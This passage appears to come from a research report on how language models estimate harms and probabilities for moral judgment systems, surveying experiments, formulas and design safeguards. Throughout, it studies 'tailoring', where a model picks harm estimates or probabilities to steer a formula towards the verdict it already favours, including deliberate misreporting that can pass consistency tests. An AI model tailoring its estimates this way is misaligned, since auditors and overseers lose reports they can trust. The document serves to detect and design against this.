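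The two methods should give the same answer. If a customer would pay 500 dollars for one room and 400 for another, and both have the same listed price, the first offer is 100 dollars better. But the methods gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 percent of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers asked every question 15 times, so random variation between answers does not explain the disagreement. The models put inconsistent dollar values on the same things even though no verdict depended on those values.

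Probabilities have a similar problem. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 everyday scenarios and asked in separate prompts for the chance of success and the chance of failure. They scored the answers, in percentage points, with this formula:

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1. The score is the sum of a model's two answers minus 100, so a positive score means that the model tends to give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism, but the formula does not support that reading, because a model that gives success 70 and failure 50 gets the same score as one that gives success 50 and failure 70.

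This tendency matters for harm estimates because a model could give a higher risk when asked how likely an injury is than when asked how likely everyone is to stay safe. Researchers can cancel much of the skew by asking both questions and averaging the risks. If a model gives a 40 percent chance of injury and a 70 percent chance of no injury, the second answer implies a 30 percent risk, and the average is 35 percent. The skew disappeared when a scenario stated the true rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent. Wording therefore seems to matter most when a model has to estimate the probability itself, as it usually does with harms.

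### Comparing estimates with known values

When the true value of a harm is known, researchers can check whether a model's errors favour a particular verdict. Kwon and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4's estimates with the true values is the best evidence of this kind from a system with a combination rule. The overfishing experiment allowed a more detailed comparison than the repair costs did.

In that experiment, participants judged whether someone may switch to a powerful new fishing hook. One person's switch makes little difference, but if too many people switch, the fish die out. The rule, which Levine and colleagues had developed in earlier work, compares what would happen if nobody switched with what would happen if everyone who wanted to switch did so:

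p = 1 / (1 + exp(τ · (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

- *p* is the probability that people judge the switch acceptable.
- *U(0)* is how well off everyone is if nobody switches, and *U(n)* is how well off they are if all *n* interested people do.
- *τ* sets how strongly the verdict responds to the difference.
- *β* shifts all the verdicts up or down, and is unrelated to the β in Hank's formula.

GPT-4 estimated how well off everyone would be for different values of *n*, in two versions of the story with different thresholds for serious harm. Kwon and colleagues report that its estimates were exactly right. The formula's results correlated with human judgments at 0.92 when it used GPT-4's estimates and at 0.96 when it used people's own estimates. GPT-4's direct verdicts correlated with human judgments at only 0.66. The average error was 0.13 for the formula with GPT-4's estimates and 0.44 for GPT-4's direct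 verdicts.

In the fishing story, GPT-4's estimates stayed close to the truth, and the formula that used them did better than GPT-4 alone. This counts against tailoring. If GPT-4 had worked backwards from the verdicts it gave when asked directly, its estimates would have been less accurate and would have carried the faults of those verdicts into the formula, which would then have done about as badly as GPT-4 alone.

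The result is hard to extend much further. The "truth" was the researchers' own calculation of what would follow from the story, so GPT-4 may have needed little more than arithmetic to match it. Few people have strong moral feelings about fishing hooks, and GPT-4 may not have favoured any verdict firmly enough to affect its estimates. Answers on a vague scale can't be checked against a true value, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would label a broken wrist "minor" or "significant". The model also dates from March 2023, and developers have since changed how they train models on moral questions.

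Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found a less reassuring pattern in newer models. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and added a background object with a known price to each. In one sentence, the narrator donates a kidney to save a stranger and notices a nurse's watch, which is either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. In another, someone sells fake cancer medicine next to a clock. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the morality of the action and the price of the object was only 0.05.

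Models then rated economic value from −10 (close to nothing) to +10 (over a million dollars). The table shows how strongly six models' economic ratings correlated with moral ratings and with the real prices.

| Model | Correlation with morality | Correlation with price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
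| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.24 | 0.37 |

If the models had rated only the objects, the correlations with morality should have been close to zero. But the prompt asked for the economic value of each sentence and did not single out the watch or the clock, so a model could reasonably decide that a donated kidney is worth more than any watch. No people answered the same question for comparison.

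The researchers' grammar experiment avoids this ambiguity. People's ratings of grammar and morality were unrelated, but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the two correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to +10, the model rated the grammar of a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. This effect appeared mostly in open models. Altering the activations associated with morality corrected the ratings, which suggests that the moral content was distorting them.

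These models' estimates had no verdict to support, so the pattern looks more like a halo effect than a calculated adjustment. The pattern may not push a harm formula towards the verdict a model favours. If disapproval of Hank led a model to rate everything in the story lower, including the windows, its estimate of the repair price would fall and the formula would move towards "acceptable". A test with known values should therefore record the direction of each error and whether it supports the model's preferred verdict.

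### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

Most harms have no known value, so another approach is to test whether a model's stated probabilities contain the information that guides its choices. If they don't, a formula that uses those probabilities isn't using the model's own assessment.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, built two tests for tailored estimates. They used the same models and diagnostic tasks as in their work on the harm of diagnostic errors, and again asked the models for the probability and the decision in separate chats.

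One test checks whether the stated probability is sufficient, meaning that it includes everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the other 80, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. The other test checks whether the model's choices shift consistently in one direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires assuming how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

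All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, mostly by small margins. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 5 to 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. Choices usually moved in the right direction as the probability rose, with one clear violation by Llama on a task about children with fever.

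In the side experiment described earlier, Yamin and colleagues applied a sufficiency test to probabilities that models stated after seeing how serious errors would be. For three of the four models, these probabilities left out more of the information behind the decisions than probabilities stated without seeing the stakes. Llama's left out slightly less. Showing a model the stakes may therefore make its estimates less informative, as well as changing them.

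A completely tailored probability would pass the sufficiency test. A model could first decide on a diagnosis, then state 90 percent if it chose "ill" and 10 percent if it chose "not ill". Anyone who knows the probability already knows the decision, so the decision adds no further information about the patient. The model's choices also move in the right direction as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting, and this example shows that even simple misreporting can pass. A small failure of the sufficiency test is mild evidence against this extreme form of tailoring, because it shows that the model did not simply convert its decision into a number.

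*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* takes a broader approach. It covers 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. A model answered 16 separate questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single hidden number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed:

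log-odds of "yes" = α + β · (log-odds of the hidden number)

Here *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each question, and the log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). To test the idea, the researchers inferred the hidden number from some answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, these predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, but it was much worse at predicting what weaker models would do.

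These results make it unlikely that a strong model's stated probabilities are unrelated to its behaviour, but they don't show that the hidden number is an honest belief. An overall lean towards testing a patient could also push all 16 answers in the same direction, and a single number would describe that lean just as well. The strongest models came close to following instructions about when to act, so the same case could lead to "yes" at a threshold of 10 percent and "no" at 33 percent. That rules out a fixed yes-or-no verdict behind every answer, but not a graded lean.

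In a further experiment in the study, two models wrote several chains of thought about the same case and stated a probability after each. About half the variation in the probabilities came from which chain of thought the model had written. A blind estimate based on one chain of thought could therefore differ from a later estimate by chance, so researchers running these tests should average over several.

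Asking models what drove their choices is simpler but unreliable, as Freedman and Toni (2026) show in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The models picked an option and named the attribute that mattered most. A simple weighted sum of the attributes, fitted to each model's earlier choices, predicted 80.4 percent of its new ones. The attribute a model named matched the most influential one in the weighted sum only 61.0 percent of the time.

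Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. The disagreement fell to 11 percent where the leading attribute was clearest. Freedman and Toni also tested 314 mismatches by removing attributes from the descriptions. The choice changed in 59 percent of cases when they removed the attribute identified by the weighted sum, compared with 36 percent when they removed the one the model had named. The models received these ratings rather than estimating them, so they could not tailor them. But if a model cannot reliably name the main influence on its choice between drugs, its own account is weak evidence of whether its moral view influenced a repair price.

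### Why agreement with human verdicts is not enough

Developers usually judge these systems by how well their verdicts match human ones. This test cannot detect tailoring, and tailoring may even raise the score. Suppose a model's direct verdicts agree with most people's on 90 of 100 acts, but putting its honest harm estimates through an imperfect formula gives the popular verdict on only 84. If the model instead chose each estimate so that the formula produced its direct verdict, the system would match most people on 90. Developers would see a six-point improvement, even though the estimates would contain no information about the harm beyond the model's verdict on the act.

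Fitting a rule to human judgments can make this worse. Kwon and colleagues' regression methods give more weight to features that predict human verdicts well. If a model's answer to "How much did the kid need to do that?" partly reflects whether it approves of the cannonball, that answer may predict human approval unusually well and so receive more weight. SafetyAnalyst also fitted its weights to requests already marked harmful or harmless, so labels that partly reflected the model's overall view could gain influence in the same way.

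The overfishing experiment shows that accuracy about the facts and agreement with people can conflict. People thought everyone would be worse off as the number of users approached the harmful threshold, although in the story the damage occurred only beyond it. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. Kwon and colleagues conclude that its more accurate estimates made the formula worse at predicting human verdicts, because psychologists had developed it for people's distorted estimates. A developer who chose between models by their agreement with people could therefore reject the one with the more accurate estimates.

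## Designs that leave less room for tailoring

Designers can make tailoring harder without first measuring how often it happens. They can control what a model sees when it states a harm estimate and show readers how much the verdict depends on that estimate. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from essay grading, forecasting and decisions about risk, so it applies to harm estimates only by analogy.

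### Asking without the verdict

A system can use blind elicitation, requesting each estimate in a separate call that doesn't ask for a verdict or mention the combination rule. In Hank's case, without the offer or β, the model can't work out the break-even value and so can't aim for it.

Hiding the stakes from a model seems to change its estimates. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models 200 short descriptions, such as one of a student who had passed none of nine courses, and asked how likely the student was to drop out. In a new chat, they repeated the description, added the costs of unnecessary support and of a missed dropout, and asked for a probability and a decision. The costs are not evidence about the student, but when the models answered directly, their probabilities typically shifted by 0.16 to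 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for random variation. The researchers measured the size of the shifts but not their direction, so the shifts may not have favoured any particular decision.

A model can infer the purpose of an estimate from the story, so leaving out the request for a verdict is not enough. Kwon and colleagues did not ask for a verdict in the chats where they collected GPT-4's estimates, but those chats contained Hank's whole story. In Method 1, GPT-4 also rated all the features of a scenario in a single reply. Moral content can affect an estimate even when no verdict is at stake, as Cho and colleagues found with ratings of economic value.

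A designer could remove the moral context too, but some estimates need it. A window costs the same to replace whoever broke it, but the neighbour's distress probably depends on whether the damage was an accident or a stranger paid to have it done. Without that information, a model's estimate of the distress may be unbiased but won't fit the case. Another model could first rewrite the story as a neutral description of the damage. But that model would be given the whole story, and it could influence the price estimate by mentioning or omitting that the windows were double-glazed.

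Separate calls are also expensive when a system needs many estimates. Li and colleagues' method took 2,981 calls to GPT-4o and cost $3.20 to analyse one request. Their two small models make the system practical because they need only one call each, but each model writes every label with its earlier labels in its context.

### Judging one criterion at a time

Judging each criterion in a separate call also prevents rubric interference, where the answer on one criterion influences the next. Some researchers recommend separate judging to avoid halo effects.

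Giving a model one criterion at a time does not necessarily make its scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive models judge 5,003 items that people had already judged, from nine collections that included chemistry answers, medical conversations and learners' essays. Each model judged every item twice, once given a single criterion and once given the whole rubric.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
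|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that differed between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Judgments that changed when the whole-rubric run was repeated on a sample | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Gain in accuracy from the whole rubric (percentage points) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Cost of separate judging relative to the whole rubric | 1.82 times | 1.79 times | 1.23 times |

The method changed more judgments than a rerun did, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Across the 27 combinations of model and collection, accuracy with the whole rubric was higher in 13, lower in 11 and the same in 3. Only two differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons, and both were gains of about six points for the whole rubric on the learners' essays.

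Separate judging could still be worthwhile for harm estimates if it makes errors less likely to point in the same direction. Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure whether it does. But every call still describes the same act, so a model that disapproves of Hank in one call may disapprove of him in all of them.

Training can produce similar answers with less computation. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains a model to judge a full list of criteria as it would judge each one alone. For Qwen3-8B, this raised agreement between the two methods from 77 to 91 percent on scientific answers. It did not help the larger Qwen3-32B on medical conversations, where agreement stayed at about 88 percent. Because the model is trained to match its separate judgments, it also keeps any bias in them.

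### Dividing the work among models

Because SafetyAnalyst has separate models for harms and benefits, a model that has just listed a serious harm cannot add a benefit to offset it. However, Li and colleagues trained both models from the same version of Llama, on trees written by the same group of larger models, so they may well share biases.

Asking a model only for harms can also lead it to list some for a harmless request. In one published illustration, someone asks what led to the Rwandan genocide, and the tree lists violence and extremism among the possible harms to that person. The effects shown have a low likelihood, so they barely change the fitted formula's result, but they might count for more in a formula with different weights.

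Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, divided the work further. The analytic hierarchy process is a method for choosing between options using several criteria. The decision maker compares the criteria two at a time, rating their relative importance from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method calculates a weight for each criterion from these ratings and selects the option with the highest weighted score.

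The method includes a check for contradictions. If severity matters three times as much as likelihood, and likelihood twice as much as the number of people affected, then severity should matter six times as much as the number of people. The *consistency ratio* measures departures from this pattern:

CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) · RI)

- *n* is the number of criteria.
- *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons, which equals *n* when the comparisons agree perfectly and is larger when they do not.
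- *RI* is a reference value for random comparisons, 0.58 for three criteria.

A model that answers "six times" gets a ratio of 0. If it answers "twice", λ is about 3.14 and the ratio is 0.12, above the usual limit of 0.1. The check would not detect a model that consistently exaggerated the importance of severity to reach a verdict, because its comparisons would agree with each other.

In Han and colleagues' hand-built version, one agent summarises the problem, a second lists criteria, a third compares them, and a fourth scores the options and chooses one. All four run on the same language model. The agent that sets the weights can see the question and the options, so it could favour criteria that suit a particular answer, which a fixed combination rule would prevent.

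On 60 legal questions, the hand-built version did worse than ordinary prompting for all four models tested. For example, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent. When a coordinating agent designed the other agents, GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 82 percent, about five more correct answers than with ordinary prompting, but Qwen2.5's fell from 72 to 65 percent. The study did not test whether dividing the work made the inputs more independent.

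Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *k* forecasters have errors of the same typical size σ, and every pair has the correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is:

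σ · √((1 + (k − 1) · ρ) / k)

Averaging three forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 percent if the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 32 percent if the correlation is 0.2. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the forecasters share.

Choosing better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different providers. Rao and Callison-Burch found that very different kinds of judge also share errors. They examined 84 judgments on which Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities without written reasoning, was confidently wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Taking the median of several judges' scores never significantly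 improved on the most accurate judge.

None of these experiments involved moral disapproval. But if several models have learned from similar text that an act is both wrong and harmful, consulting all of them could make a shared bias look like independent confirmation.

### Anchored scales and outside data

An anchored scale defines each possible answer, which should make it harder to choose a label just because it suits a verdict. SafetyAnalyst anchors its likelihood labels with percentages and its extent labels with descriptions. A boundary at 70 percent only helps someone who can estimate the percentage, and the percentages did not clearly make the labels easier to agree on. Depending on which model wrote the harm trees, people accepted 68 to 80 percent of the likelihood labels and 68 to 82 percent of the extent labels.

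Descriptions of scoring levels can also leave a lot of room for interpretation. For the learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, human raters gave 36 percent of their scores at the top two of five levels. No language model gave more than 4.2 percent of its scores at those levels, although the models had a description of every level. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the descriptions left out. They suggest adding example essays for each level and naming observable features, but have not tested either change.

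A harm scale could define its levels by observable outcomes, such as "needs hospital treatment" or "misses more than a week of work", which are easier to check than "significant". The model would still have to predict the outcome, but an auditor could compare its predictions with hospital or employment records.

Where data exist, software can look up the value instead of asking the model for it. A glazier's price list, for example, would remove most of the model's discretion over the cost of Hank's windows. Stating a known rate also helps with probabilities, since it removed the skew that Cho and Koshiyama found.

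Even when a harm estimate is based on recorded data, someone has to choose which data apply. The injury rate for all swimming pools may differ greatly from the rate for supervised pools at summer camps, and a model that chooses between them can shift the estimate without changing either figure. Designers can prevent this by choosing the source before the model sees the case. For many other inputs, there may be no relevant data.

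### Reporting ranges and break-even values

A system can also show how much its verdict depends on a single number. Suppose the break-even value in Hank's case is again 500 dollars, and the model gives a best estimate and a range for two kinds of damage:

| Damage | Estimate | Range | Increase that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the windows | $450 | $380 to $620 | 11% |
| Painting the mailbox | $60 | $40 to $100 | 733% |

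The formula accepts both acts, but only the mailbox verdict holds across the whole range. For the windows, the system should report that the estimate is too uncertain to determine whether breaking them is acceptable. A reader can also see that the verdict depends on the designers' choice of β. At a price of 450 dollars, raising β from 2 to 2.3 would make breaking the windows unacceptable.

The 11 percent figure can be falsely reassuring if the price is a product of other estimates. If the model multiplied the number of panes by the hours per pane and the hourly rate, raising each by less than 4 percent would be enough to reverse the verdict. A report should include this smaller figure too.

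A model can tailor a range as easily as a single estimate, by making it too narrow or placing it on one side of the break-even value. Software can instead build a range from repeated blind estimates, but that range reflects only random variation, not a bias that affects every run. The software should also calculate the break-even value after the model has answered, since showing it earlier would give the model a target.

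### Training a model to keep its estimate

Sometimes a model has to see the stakes, because the facts it needs come with them. Training could then help it keep its estimates steady, but the details matter. Suppose unnecessary support for a student costs 100 dollars and a missed dropout costs 1,000. Offering support is worthwhile if the probability of dropping out is at least:

p* = 100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

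A model that states a probability of 5 percent and still offers support is incoherent. It could become coherent by withholding support. It could also keep offering support and raise its stated probability to 10 percent, which would be tailoring the estimate to fit the decision. Training that rewarded only agreement between estimate and decision would encourage both changes equally.

Yamin and colleagues train a model to make decisions that match its beliefs. They first ask it for a probability five times without showing it the costs, and average the answers. They then train it on examples that pair this average with the decision it implies. The model also learns to give the same estimate after it has seen the costs.

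Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same answer. Training reduced these contradictions in every model and cut the typical shift in the stated probability to between 0.02 and 0.12. But the shift was two to three times as large on subjects missing from the training examples as on subjects they covered. The examples came from areas such as finance, medicine and education, so the training might work less well on moral stories.

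When software applies the combination rule, the model does not need to learn how to make the decision. Software is also more dependable at that step, since even capable models do not always act as their stated probabilities and instructions imply, according to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The training is then useful for making the estimate steadier, but it does not correct the blind estimate against actual outcomes. A model biased by the description of an act would learn to repeat the biased number consistently.

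The same study trained models to notice when a prompt left out the cost of an error. When answering directly, the models identified what was missing, if anything, in 11 to 43 percent of cases before training and in at least 85 percent afterwards. Similar training might help with blind elicitation, where a model given a stripped-down description should say when a fact it needs is missing instead of inventing one. However, the study withheld only costs, not facts about the case.

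Another kind of training makes a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced individual reasoning steps with irrelevant facts and trained three small models on examples where this made the original answer much less likely. The models' answers then depended more on the steps, in both arithmetic and yes-or-no questions. *LIFT* reports no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B fell from 50 to 41 percent on one set of arithmetic problems, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Such training might tie the price of Hank's windows more closely to the hours and the hourly rate, but the model could still choose the hours to suit a verdict.

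### What an auditor can dispute

If the model tailors its estimates despite these precautions, a human auditor still has a specific number to dispute. The verdict "acceptable" alone would give the auditor little to check, but an auditor who also sees a price of 450 dollars and a break-even value of 500 can ask a glazier for a quote. A quote of 540 dollars would reverse the verdict, and the auditor would not have to prove why the model's price was too low.

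The break-even values also show where checking is worthwhile. The auditor can get a quote for the windows and skip the mailbox. Over many cases, the quotes would show whether the model's errors tend to favour one verdict. Real quotes are important because the auditor may also have moral views about Hank, and the people in Kwon and colleagues' study often overestimated repair costs.

Auditors gain less when they have no external value to check an estimate against, although they can at least argue over whether one harm is "minor" or "significant" rather than over the whole act. An omitted harm, like the one in the honey request, has no number to dispute, so an auditor would have to notice it, add it and run the formula again.
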